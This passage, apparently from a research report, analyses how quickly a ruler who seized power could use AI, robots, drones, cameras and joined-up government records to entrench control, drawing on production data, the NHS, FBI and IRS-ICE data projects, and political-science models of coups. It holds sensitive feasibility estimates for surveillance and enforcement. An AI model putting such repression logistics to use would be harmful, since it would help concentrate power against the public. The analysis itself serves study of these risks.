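Most of the wheeled robots, the largest category in the table, are vacuum cleaners, which would be of little use to a dictator. The humanoid trend is also less impressive than it looks, because it is easy to double output from a few hundred machines and most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, not for work. If the trend continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but Denain and Rivière call this extrapolation much more speculative than the others. They trust the quadruped trend more, because buyers use these machines for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers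 have cut quadruped prices by over 90 per cent relative to the American firm Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600.

### What happens when demand jumps

Wars show how fast factories can expand when a government badly wants something. The table gives the factor by which yearly output grew before demand jumped, the factor by which it grew afterward, and the ratio between the two.

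| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

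Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a demand shock multiplies the growth rate by 1.4 to 2.2. That range excludes the fastest case, rubber, and the slowest, drones. Quadruped output currently grows about 2.3-fold a year. A shock of this size would raise that to three- to fivefold, so output would double every five to eight months. Output of drones and other established types would double every 10 to 16 months.

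It's unclear whether wartime production overstates how quickly robots could be built. A robot that could replace most manual workers would attract far more money than tanks did, but wartime governments could order car makers to stop making cars. A dictator could give the same order, though only to factories at home. Even with wartime urgency and government money, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

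### Factories and reducers

Building new factories causes the first delay. Denain and Rivière estimate that a plant usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or six to nine if cost is not a constraint, and at least two years in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In the United States, converting a car plant takes six to ten months, which is quicker than building a new plant. Commercial projects can be slower, even in China. Unitree, one of the two largest humanoid makers, plans a plant for 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 quadrupeds a year and expects to spend two years building it, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

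To make 10 million humanoid robots a year, the world would need roughly twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 people and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000, which are not large numbers for a big industrial country.

The second delay comes from reducers, the precision gearboxes that sit between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force. A reducer trades speed for force, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers. In Denain and Rivière's parts list, six are planetary reducers, which go into load-bearing joints such as the thighs. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, set the same limit, since two million are made a year and each robot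 needs four.

Reducer makers can expand production because they work to tolerances of micrometres, rather than the nanometres of chip-making, and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and that a sudden jump in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Each hand of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, has about 50 actuators, the powered units that move its joints. If other makers copied this design, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. Warehouse robots can often manage with simple grippers, but a robot that has to handcuff someone or search a cell probably needs dexterous hands.

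### Output by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where demand jumps at the end of 2027 and manufacturers spend much of 2028 building factories. They judge that a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. For quadrupeds, they judge 2 to 5 million a year clearly achievable, and their central estimate is 8 to 15 million.

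Drone makers can respond sooner because they don't depend on purpose-built factories. Workshops in Ukraine raised production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera, to over two million a year. Denain and Rivière think the world could make 100 to 200 million drones of all kinds a year by the end of 2030 without hitting hard limits.

All these estimates assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and that robots don't help build more robots. The expansion could go faster than estimated if AI managed the work better than people do, or if robots assembled other robots. The scenario also assumes that someone has already invented a robot that can do most manual work. Until that happens, there is no reason for demand to jump.

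### Humanoid shipments in 2026

Makers shipped more humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 than Epoch counted for all of 2025, though estimates of the total range from about 19,100 to nearly 25,000. The lowest is from Smart Analytics Global, as reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026), and the highest is from IDC, as reported in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives a figure of over 22,000.

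Chinese industry bodies give higher shipment counts for Chinese makers alone. One alliance counted over 30,000 humanoid robots (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 counted over 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a humanoid. Unitree excludes wheeled robots from its own total. Smart Analytics Global includes wheeled models from AgiBot, the largest maker, according to Humanoid.guide's *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs*. Totals also depend on whether robots are counted when they are built, shipped or sold. In 2025 Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, according to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid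 factory push*. These figures differ by less than 10 per cent, so the timing of the count can't explain a twofold difference.

The research firms' numbers for the two biggest makers are fairly close, at 8,400 to 9,700 robots for AgiBot and 5,000 to just over 7,000 for Unitree. Most of the extra robots in the 40,000 figure therefore probably come from smaller makers or are machines that the other counts exclude. This is partly guesswork because the committee did not disclose its method, as 廖 points out.

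It is much clearer where the robots come from. Smart Analytics Global and the committee both put the Chinese makers' share at about 97 per cent, even though one total is twice the other. IDC puts it at 95 per cent. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, explains that the 77.9 per cent in some headlines is the share that Chinese customers bought. For now, a ruler outside China who wanted humanoids in bulk would have to import them from China, which could refuse to sell.

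Few of these machines do anything like an enforcer's job. In Counterpoint Research's breakdown, entertainment, research and the collection of training data account for more than 60 per cent of shipments, and manufacturing for 13 per cent. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 per cent, but its commercial category may include companies that rent out dancing robots.

Humanoid robot shipments are still rising quickly. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), a pace of about 64,000 a year. Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000 for 2030, and IDC forecasts more than 750,000. Both forecasts are well below Epoch's range, as one would expect, because they don't assume a sudden jump in demand.

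Tesla wants its production line in Fremont, California, to eventually make 20,000 Optimus robots a week. That is about a million a year, many times what the whole world was making in October 2026. Elon Musk told investors it would take at least another year, possibly longer, to reach that rate, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. The full headline of TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids*, published that October, had production ramping up to 20,000 a week, but this widely read figure is far too high as a measure of current output. Tesla has not published its current output, as 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, notes, and Musk expects the slowest supplier of the robot's roughly 10,000 parts to limit how fast production grows. At full speed, this one line would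 need twice the world's current output of planetary reducers, if Optimus used as many as the robot in Epoch's parts list.

### How many robots a country would take

In 1995 James Quinlivan, an analyst at the US research organisation RAND, compared how many security personnel governments had needed to keep order in different places. A common reading of his work is that stability operations, in which a force tries to hold a country that may be resisting it, need 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, a country of 100 million people would need two million. If each robot did the work of two people, because it doesn't need sleep or leave, the ruler would need a million robots.

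| World humanoid output per year | Time to get 1 million with all of it | Time with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 44,000 (pace of early 2026) | 23 years | 227 years |
| 64,000 (pace of the third quarter of 2026) | 16 years | 156 years |
| 1.5 million (low end of Epoch's "clearly achievable" range) | 8 months | 6.7 years |
| 3 million (high end of that range) | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 10 million (high end of what Epoch finds plausible) | 5 weeks | 1 year |

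No ruler could buy the world's entire output, so the last column is more realistic, and even a tenth would be a lot for most countries. A ruler who controlled the factories could get far more. Someone who seized power in China would start with nearly the entire industry, and someone who seized power in the United States after Tesla's line had reached full speed could have a million robots in a year.

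The times in the first two rows are too long because output is growing. If output doubled every year from 44,000 robots a year, a ruler who took all of it would have a million robots after about four years, and one who took a tenth would have a million after a little over seven.

The rows based on Epoch's range are too optimistic for anyone who seizes power before 2030, because they use a production rate that factories would reach only at the end of that year. Suppose world output stays at 200,000 a year through 2028, then grows at a constant percentage rate to between 1.5 and 3 million a year by the end of 2030. From 2028 through 2030, factories would make 1.5 to 2.3 million humanoids in total. A ruler who took a tenth of output from the start would have 150,000 to 230,000, about a fifth of the force.

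Robots also wear out. Lambert reports that Musk said Tesla still has to make sure Optimus doesn't fail after a month of use. Even if robots lasted three years, a force of one million would need about 333,000 replacements a year. At a tenth of Epoch's range, or 150,000 to 300,000 robots a year, the force would level off at between 450,000 and 900,000 unless output kept growing.

The ratio may be too high. Quinlivan drew the high figures from places such as Malaya and Northern Ireland, where the British faced armed insurgents, and gave one to four per 1,000 for policing a peaceful population. At four per 1,000, the same country would need only 200,000 robots. The number needed depends heavily on how many people resist, which the ruler can't know in advance. A robot that worked round the clock might also do the work of four people rather than two, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time guard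 works about 40.

### Killing, watching, arresting and guarding

Enforcers kill, watch, arrest and guard, and machines in 2026 are much better at some of these tasks than at others. The arithmetic so far does not account for these differences between security posts.

Killing is the easiest part of enforcement to automate. Ukraine and Russia fire millions of cheap, deadly drones at each other. Human pilots usually steer them, although some drones can follow a target by themselves over the last stretch. Remote-controlled ground robots with machine guns have also fought in Ukraine. In 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, killed a gunman by sending in a bomb-disposal robot with an explosive charge. A ruler could therefore give a few thousand trusted pilots the firepower of a much larger force, even if no machine made its own decisions. But a new ruler often needs people alive, for example to have a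 colonel order a regiment to stand down or name the other plotters.

Machines are also good at surveillance. Fixed cameras can watch a street all day, and American police forces already send drones to emergencies ahead of officers. A small battery-powered drone can fly for only about half an hour, so continuous coverage would require several drones for each position, plus charging stations. Four-legged robots can patrol a fence or a warehouse for longer and climb stairs that would stop a wheeled robot.

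Arrests are much harder to automate. To arrest someone who resists, officers have to get through a door, identify the right person, overpower them without killing them, search them and put them in a vehicle. No robot on sale in 2026 can do this reliably. The work requires strong, careful hands, which Tesla's engineers find the hardest part of a robot to design. TechRepublic reports that Smart Analytics Global also lists reliability, safety and accurate handling among the problems humanoid makers haven't solved. A drone can frighten someone into surrendering, but a person still has to collect them.

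Machines can do only part of a guard's job. They can already watch a perimeter, and South Korea has installed armed sentry guns near its border with North Korea that can detect people and fire when an operator approves. Indoor patrol has gone less well. In 2023 New York's police tried a wheeled robot in the Times Square subway station, with officers beside it, and retired it after a few months. Prisons are even harder to automate, because guards deliver meals, search cells, break up fights and take sick prisoners to hospital. Automatic doors and cameras can reduce the number of guards on a wing, but some guards are still needed.

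A ruler in 2026 could therefore use machines to replace many of the people who do surveillance and some of those who kill, but would need about as many people as before to make arrests and run prisons. If arrests and prisons accounted for half of the two million posts, the ruler would still need a million people, regardless of how many drones were available.

### Cameras are plentiful, but installing them takes time

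Sensors are different because the world already makes enough of them. Factories produce about seven billion cameras a year by Denain and Rivière's count. Most of these are presumably small modules for phones rather than weatherproof street cameras, but at this volume the core component is easy to get. One camera for every ten people in a country of 100 million would take 10 million cameras, about half a day's world output.

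If a crew of two can mount, wire and test five cameras a day and works 250 days a year, the ruler would need 8,000 crews to install 10 million cameras in one year. That is possible for a large country, but the crews also need ladders, cable and permission to enter buildings, and they are slow and vulnerable in the districts where people are most hostile.

Powering 10 million cameras would be easier than handling their data. At 10 watts each, they would use about 100 megawatts, a fraction of one large power station's output, though each would still need a connection and some way to keep working in a blackout. If each camera sent a modest two megabits per second, together they would send 20 terabits per second, and a month of recordings would fill about 6.5 billion gigabytes. It would be cheaper for the cameras to analyse the video themselves and send only alerts, but then nobody could go back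 and search for a face that the software wasn't looking for at the time. If one camera in twenty failed each year through weather, faults or vandalism, crews would have to make half a million repairs a year.

In 2015, China gave itself until 2020 to cover all important public areas with cameras, and it was adding to networks it had been building for a decade. A new ruler could save years by taking over existing cameras and tracking phones, which people pay for, charge and carry themselves. Most of the remaining work would be connecting systems that different owners built, which depends more on the state's computers than on its cameras.

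### Replacing only the units that matter

Supporters of the fast view can answer that a ruler needs only enough robots to stop the next coup, which is far fewer than a million. If a presidential guard has 5,000 soldiers and each robot fills two posts, the ruler needs 2,500 robots. At the early 2026 rate, the world produces that many in three weeks, and a tenth of that output would supply them in seven months. Even now, manufacturing capacity wouldn't be the main obstacle to replacing a force this small.

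This is a good reply, because other insiders are the main danger to a new ruler. Machines are also best at the kind of work a palace guard does, which is mostly watching a perimeter and shooting at people who try to cross it. With drones, sentry guns and a few carefully chosen humans, a ruler might make an armed assault on the palace very dangerous for the attackers within months of taking power, long before humanoid robots could join the police.

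Rival officers can get the same machines as the ruler. Cheap drones have made armoured vehicles and fixed positions easier to attack, and an army that the ruler hasn't yet purged has many people who can fly them. The ruler would need either much better drones than everyone else or control over who holds them, and gaining that control is itself part of consolidation. A small automated guard also needs technicians to charge, repair and update it. A few dozen of these technicians could disable the whole guard, so the ruler would have to trust them about as much as earlier rulers trusted their bodyguards.

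A ruler also needs to secure more than the palace, because plotters can win over other units from a broadcasting station or an army headquarters without attacking the ruler's guard. To stop them, the ruler must be able to send enforcers to those places and to the officers' homes. Arresting forty colonels on the same night might take four hundred enforcers, ten for each colonel, and in 2026 all of the enforcers would still have to be human.

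## How quickly a new regime could join up government records and systems

Enforcers who want to arrest forty colonels at home need their addresses. A state usually has these already, along with records of most people's tax returns, vehicles, border crossings and medical history. But separate agencies keep these records in systems built decades apart for different purposes, so a ruler who wants a single profile of every citizen has to join the systems.

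### Why joining records is slow

Much government software is old. In 2016 the US Social Security Administration still had more than 60 million lines of code in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Old programs often work reliably, but few people can change them safely, because they contain rules that nobody wrote down anywhere else. For example, a line that adds a small sum to certain pensions might be a mistake, or it might carry out a court ruling from 1987.

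Two agencies can join their records fairly easily if both store the same identity number for each person. Otherwise they have to match names, addresses and dates of birth, which people misspell, change or leave out. The records themselves may also be wrong. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six surveillance and policing systems, cites reports that many national police databases in the United States are routinely out of date or contain errors.

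Agencies guard their data, sometimes because the law requires it and sometimes because it gives them influence. After a coup, a security chief has an extra reason to keep the best files from rivals. The ruler also has a reason to hesitate to combine records, since whoever runs the combined system can look up the ruler's own allies.

### How small matching errors add up

Suppose an agency builds profiles by matching each person to records in n databases, and each match is right with probability p. If the errors are independent, then:

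share of profiles with at least one wrong match = 1 − pⁿ

If a regime links ten databases and each match is right 98 per cent of the time, about 18 per cent of profiles (1 − 0.98¹⁰) would contain something about somebody else. In a country of 100 million people, that is about 18 million profiles.

| Databases joined | 98% of matches right | 99% right | 99.9% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
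| 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 45.5% | 26.0% | 3.0% |

Matching errors are correlated across databases, because people with common names or several addresses are hard to match in all of them. If the same 2 per cent of people were mismatched in all ten databases, only 2 per cent of profiles would be wrong, though those would be wrong throughout. If each database mismatched a different 2 per cent, 20 per cent of profiles would contain an error. Many wrong matches, such as a stranger's library card added to a profile, are also harmless, but adding a stranger's arrest warrant is a serious error.

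When linking records, an agency can avoid wrong matches by accepting only exact ones, but then it misses many correct matches. Better software improves this trade-off, and a shared identity number improves it much more.

### Britain's health records

England's National Programme for IT in the NHS, launched in 2002, was supposed to give every patient an electronic record that doctors and hospitals could share. The Department of Health signed five ten-year contracts worth about £5 billion and expected to finish by 2010. In *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), the National Audit Office put the expected cost of the whole programme at £11.4 billion and concluded that the £2.7 billion already spent on detailed care records had not been value for money. None of the 35 mental health trusts in the North, Midlands and East had received its system. A simpler summary record existed for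 5.8 million of a possible 54 million patients.

Some of the programme worked well. Suppliers finished the broadband network and the central set of applications known as the Spine, and a system for sharing X-rays helped raise the share of X-rays reported on within 48 hours from 40 to 75 per cent. The detailed records failed because software arrived late and hospitals worked in different ways, so suppliers had to tailor the software far more than they expected. One supplier left, the department dismissed another after a dispute over who should pay for changes, and staff resisted systems that had serious faults.

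In 2009 the department stopped trying to replace every system and let hospitals build on the ones they had. It estimated that making the different systems work together would cost at least £220 million, a small fraction of the original contracts. The government announced in September 2011 that it would dismantle the programme, but the National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement* put the costs after March 2012 at £2.5 billion.

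### The FBI's case files

The FBI had a seemingly easier task, because it only needed to organise its own files. It also had plenty of political support. After the attacks of September 2001, investigators found that field offices had held pieces of relevant information but could not combine them. Congress added $78 million to speed up Trilogy, a programme to replace the bureau's computers, networks and case software.

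The extra money saved almost no time. *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy* (2005), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found that contractors finished the computers and networks in April 2004, only a month ahead of the target date set before the project was accelerated. The case software, Virtual Case File, never worked, and the FBI abandoned it in 2005 after more than three years and $170 million.

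According to Lerner (2026), in *How the FBI blew $1 billion on an efficiency project*, the FBI and its contractor spent six months writing more than 800 pages of requirements for new software and then made them difficult to change. The FBI still asked for over 400 changes in a year. When the contractor delivered the software, the search function did not work.

The successor, Sentinel, was due in December 2009 at a cost of $425 million. By June 2010, an independent assessment estimated that it would need another six years and $351 million. The FBI then took over the work from the contractor, Lockheed Martin. Lerner reports that the FBI cut the staff from hundreds of people to around 40, fewer than half of whom did hands-on development, and that the team demonstrated working software to executives every two weeks. The FBI launched Sentinel across the bureau in July 2012, about 21 months after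 taking over.

The small team also had less to build, so the earlier failures may have been less avoidable than this suggests. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Status of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Sentinel Program* (2014) notes that the FBI dropped some planned functions and kept running older systems that Sentinel was supposed to replace. Most employees who answered the auditors' survey thought Sentinel had helped the bureau. But only 42 per cent of those who used its search function, probably the one a secret police force would care about most, often got the results they needed.

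### Combining American data in 2025 and 2026

Both projects predate modern AI, and neither had a government willing to proceed despite legal objections. The US government's effort from 2025 to combine tax, social security and immigration data is a better test of how much political force can speed up this work. President Donald Trump ordered agencies in March 2025 to remove barriers to sharing data. Schwartz and Trujillo (2026) describe the effort as unlawful and chaotic in *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*. They wrote it for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes the effort.

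On 7 April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed that the tax agency, the IRS, would give addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for criminal investigations. The acting head of the IRS resigned over the agreement (Hussein, 2026, *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal*). The agency's chief lawyer refused a demand for more than seven million addresses and lost his post two days later (Asher-Schapiro, 2025, *The IRS Is Building a Vast System*). Engineers kept building the data-sharing system, though one warned that it would very probably send out wrong addresses.

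ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people on 27 June, and the IRS replied on 7 August. It had taken four months to get from a signed agreement to a bulk transfer, which is very fast by the standards of the NHS or the FBI. But Bloomberg Government's *IRS Mistakenly Shares Data on Thousands of Immigrants With ICE* (2026) reports that the IRS could verify only 47,289 of the people, or 3.7 per cent.

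*The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA), explains what went wrong. ICE's list had no consistent format. When an entry had no taxpayer number, the IRS program looked for an exact match on name and address, so neither "AVENUE" nor "AVE." matched "AVE". But the program accepted almost any five- or nine-digit number as a postcode. It let through entries that gave the postcode as 99999 or stated that the person had refused to provide an address. The IRS estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the people it matched had incomplete or insufficient addresses in ICE's request.

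TIGTA did not count the correct matches the program missed, and some people on ICE's list may never have filed a tax return. Still, the program both missed correct matches and accepted wrong ones.

Courts then stopped most of the project. One judge restricted further transfers in November 2025 and found in February 2026 that the IRS had broken the law, although an appeals court in a separate case declined to block the agreement. ICE and its parent department said they would not use the data while the lawsuits continued. TaxProf Blog's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons to ICE* (2026) describes immigration officials' efforts to get taxpayer numbers from private companies instead, which critics called a way around the court orders.

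The government got much further with SAVE, a tool for checking immigration status that originally covered only people born abroad. Officials connected it to Social Security records so that it could also check citizens born in the United States. By September 2025, states had used it to check more than 33 million voters, according to NPR's *A lawsuit tries to block the Trump administration's efforts* (2025). A judge blocked the expanded system in June 2026, but the Supreme Court allowed its use again that September, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

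SAVE probably went faster because Social Security numbers gave officials a common key and because the tool only had to answer a narrow question about citizenship. Even so, it wrongly flagged some eligible voters. Such errors occur partly because Social Security records do not always show when an immigrant has become a citizen, and faster computers cannot supply information that was never recorded.

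EPIC, a privacy organisation, describes a larger step that followed on 31 March 2026, an order telling three federal agencies to compile lists of confirmed citizens in every state. The federal government also demanded the states' own voter rolls and sued 30 states and the District of Columbia for refusing, according to CREW's *The Trump admin wants to put your private data in one place*. Although the president could replace an IRS lawyer in two days, he had no such power over state election offices.

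After eighteen months of pressure, the government had several working connections between databases, but none amounted to a single profile of every resident. A ruler who had seized power could ignore the judges and perhaps the states, which would remove much of the delay after August 2025. But ignoring the courts would not have improved the 3.7 per cent match rate, which came before they stepped in.

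### What AI could speed up

AI could have fixed part of the IRS's problem quickly. Late-2026 systems can recognise that "JOHN MICHAEL DOE" and "JOHNMICHAEL DOE" are probably the same person, compare dates of birth and past addresses, and send doubtful cases to an official. If an entry gives no address, they cannot work out where the person lives unless another database contains that information.

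AI can also help replace old software. Morgan Stanley built a tool that turns old code into plain-English descriptions, which its developers use to rewrite the code. By mid-2025 the tool had processed nine million lines and, by the bank's count, saved 280,000 hours, or about 155 years of one person's work. The Social Security Administration's COBOL code was nearly seven times as long. Late-2026 systems can also write much of the replacement code, so the savings should now be larger.

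Testing would take longer to automate fully. An AI could write a new pension program, run it on ten years of old payments over a weekend and list every case where its results differ from the old program's. Someone with authority would then have to decide which result was right, and the only person who knew that a difference came from a 1987 court ruling might have retired. A dictator could tell the AI to accept the differences. That might be tolerable for pensions, but a payroll error that left a regiment unpaid would be dangerous in the first months after a coup.

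However, a new regime may not need to rewrite the old software. Sentinel's first phase put a modern web page in front of the FBI's old case system, and the bureau's agents were using it about fifteen months after the contract began. AI agents could do something similar by operating old programs through the same screens clerks use. This would leave the bad records and matching errors in place, but it would avoid the part of modernisation that has most often failed.

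### Technical and organisational delays

How much AI would help depends on how much of the delay is technical, and little of the FBI's delay was. Sentinel launched 133 months after the first contract in June 2001, and the in-house team needed only the last 21 of those months. The inspector general listed eight reasons for Trilogy's delays and extra costs, of which at most two were mainly technical: the lack of an overall design for the bureau's systems and poor integration of the parts. The others included vague requirements, weak contracts and unrealistic schedules. Congress's Surveys and Investigations Staff blamed a lack of management expertise and high turnover among the officials in charge.

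The NHS programme is a less clear case, since some of the software was hard to build. Even so, suppliers could deliver a network and an X-ray system that worked much the same everywhere, but they struggled where thousands of people had to change how they recorded their work.

Lerner (2026), in *Sentinel, or the case of the high price of technical delivery risk*, counts at least 18 bodies that oversaw the FBI's projects and argues that they slowed decisions without preventing failure. Most were inside the FBI or the Justice Department, where one order from above could have closed them. People who expect fast consolidation could therefore argue that a dictator would avoid this delay by abolishing such bodies.

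But a dictatorship would probably make other problems worse. Purges raise the turnover of managers, and people who fear the ruler are less likely to report that a system doesn't work. Even at the FBI, a contractor's employee who complained about the quality of Virtual Case File was taken off the project. An AI that tested the software and reported directly to the ruler might solve the reporting problem, if the ruler wanted to hear the results.

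### How little integration repression needs

These difficulties matter less if a ruler can manage without joined-up records. Police at a checkpoint need only a list of wanted people and a way to check identity cards or faces against it. A list of 10,000 names and photographs fits on a phone. Building it may take one match per person instead of ten, so at 98 per cent accuracy per match, 2 per cent of the entries would be wrong instead of 18 per cent. Myanmar's junta screens travellers in much this way. In early 2020, Chinese cities introduced health codes within weeks and used them to control people's movements.

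Sania and colleagues give two examples of crude systems that were still useful. Moscow introduced facial recognition in its metro as a way to pay fares, and by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Police also arrested past protesters shortly before big public holidays, before any new protest had begun. In Xinjiang, the police platform collected information with advanced cameras but selected people for detention using simple rules rather than machine-learning predictions.

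These examples support the reply only in part. The Xinjiang platform needed no sophisticated model, but it drew on medical, utility, location and phone data from many sources, and Moscow's system used passport and local government databases. Both belonged to established governments with obedient police, so neither shows that a new regime could assemble the data in a few weeks.

A new ruler needs even less joining up of records to make the most urgent arrests. The army's payroll or personnel office probably has the home addresses of all forty colonels in one database, which the plotters may already control. The regime can also keep collecting taxes and paying pensions without merging the tax and pension offices, by leaving the old systems alone and keeping the people who run them.

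Joined records become more useful when the ruler is looking for a colonel whom nobody suspects. Travel, bank and phone records together might show whom that colonel has been meeting. But phone records alone would show much of this, and in most countries a few companies hold nearly all of them.

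## Whether a ruler with AI still needs elites and security forces

A ruler who knows where disloyal colonels live still has to send people to arrest them, and those people might warn the colonels or join them. Dictators have always depended on armed subordinates whom they can't fully trust. AI might eventually let a ruler replace these subordinates with machines, but until the machines are ready, the ruler needs the subordinates' cooperation.

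### Insiders and the public

Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that a dictator has two separate problems to solve. He has to control the public, and he has to share power with allies, such as generals and party leaders, without letting them take over.

Dictators have been in more danger from insiders than from the public. Insiders removed most of the dictators who lost office unconstitutionally. Of the 303 such cases that Svolik could classify, only 32 were popular uprisings, and in another 30 the ruler stepped down under public pressure to democratise.

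Most rulers rely on an elite bargain, in which powerful insiders support the ruler in return for money, office or safety. No court can enforce this bargain. If the ruler breaks a promise to the head of the army, the general's only real remedy is to threaten a coup. But coups can fail, so allies often accept a loss of power instead of rebelling, and after several losses they may be too weak to resist. Svolik thinks this is how a contested autocrat occasionally becomes an established one. AI could let a ruler take power from allies much faster, but the allies would also find it easier to see what was happening.

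A ruler can also replace old allies with new ones. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, argues that new sources of wealth let dictators bring in supporters who depend on them personally, which weakens the established elite. Kaire suspects that China's AI industry may be doing this for Xi Jinping, but says it is too early to know how far it will go. If this is right, AI could help a ruler against old rivals well before robots can replace an army. But the ruler would still need elites, and a new industry takes time to produce powerful allies.

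### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove one. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Keeping the army weak makes a coup less likely, but then the army may lose to rebels or a foreign enemy.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the dilemma is less severe than it looks, because a general who overthrows the ruler also inherits the ruler's enemies. In their model, a general decides whether to stage a coup and then, if still in command, has to defeat an outside threat, which could be an invasion or a rebellion at home. A loyal general who defeats the threat keeps a benefit b, while one who has taken over gets 1. The coup itself costs c. A coup is therefore worthwhile if:

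E × (R − b) > c

Here R is the general's chance of defeating the ruler's own guards, and E is the chance of defeating the outside threat.

Suppose a general has a 75 per cent chance of beating the guards, b is 0.4 and c is 0.1. If the general also has a 75 per cent chance of beating the outside threat, the left side is 0.26 and the coup is worthwhile. If that chance is only 25 per cent, the left side falls to 0.09 and the general stays loyal.

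McMahon and Slantchev conclude that rulers are in danger mainly when they know less about the threat than their generals do. Such a ruler may overestimate the threat and give the army enough weapons to make a coup attractive, or underestimate it and leave the army too weak to fight.

AI could help the ruler by providing intelligence that doesn't depend on the generals. But it could also make coups more attractive. If surveillance keeps the public quiet, a general has less to fear after taking over, and whoever takes power probably gets the surveillance system too.

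Generals can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can decline to put down an uprising, and that competent armies often survive a change of regime, so they have less reason to save the ruler. In Romania in December 1989, the army stopped using force against protesters after the protests spread across the country, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was soon executed by firing squad. Bashar al-Assad lost power in Syria in December 2024 when much of the army stopped fighting the rebels.

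Obedient machines would prevent both kinds of betrayal, but a small automated palace guard couldn't replace the army in putting down a nationwide uprising.

### From surveillance to enforcement

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented power to see what people are doing, but stopping them still takes coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. Lian compares this to the last mile in logistics, the final trip to the customer's door, which is often the most expensive part of a delivery.

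AI should help most against shirking. If officers sent to arrest a colonel wait round the corner for an hour and then report that nobody was home, AI could catch the lie by checking their phone locations and body camera footage. AI would help much less if a whole regiment refused to leave its barracks. The ruler would find out immediately even without AI, and couldn't do much about it unless another regiment was willing to attack.

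Iran's experience in January 2026 supports part of Lian's argument. After the protests of 2022, the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the cameras did not stop women from defying the code or prevent millions of people from joining the largest protests since 1979, which reached all 31 provinces. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias.

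Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The Iranian government put it at 3,117, and HRANA, a US-based human rights group, had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February. Even the government's figure would make this one of the deadliest crackdowns on protesters in decades.

The Islamic Republic still needed human enforcers, but enough of them were willing to kill thousands of people. This counts against Amodei's suggestion that human reluctance limits repression. However, the regime had spent nearly 47 years selecting and indoctrinating its security forces. A new junta could not count on the same obedience.

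Rulers have often hired foreigners because they doubted their own soldiers. Gunitsky gives the example of the Varangian Guard, which protected the Byzantine emperors. In 2011, Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts. A rich ruler can therefore already replace some domestic enforcers without robots, although foreign soldiers can demand more money or go home.

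### When insiders expect to lose their jobs

The ruler may be in most danger after insiders realise that machines will replace them but before the machines arrive. A simple example with invented numbers shows why. An insider gains 1 a year from supporting the ruler and expects to lose this position in T years. A coup would pay 10 if it succeeded, which has probability q, and nothing if it failed. Staying loyal is then worth T and a coup is worth 10q, so the insider acts if:

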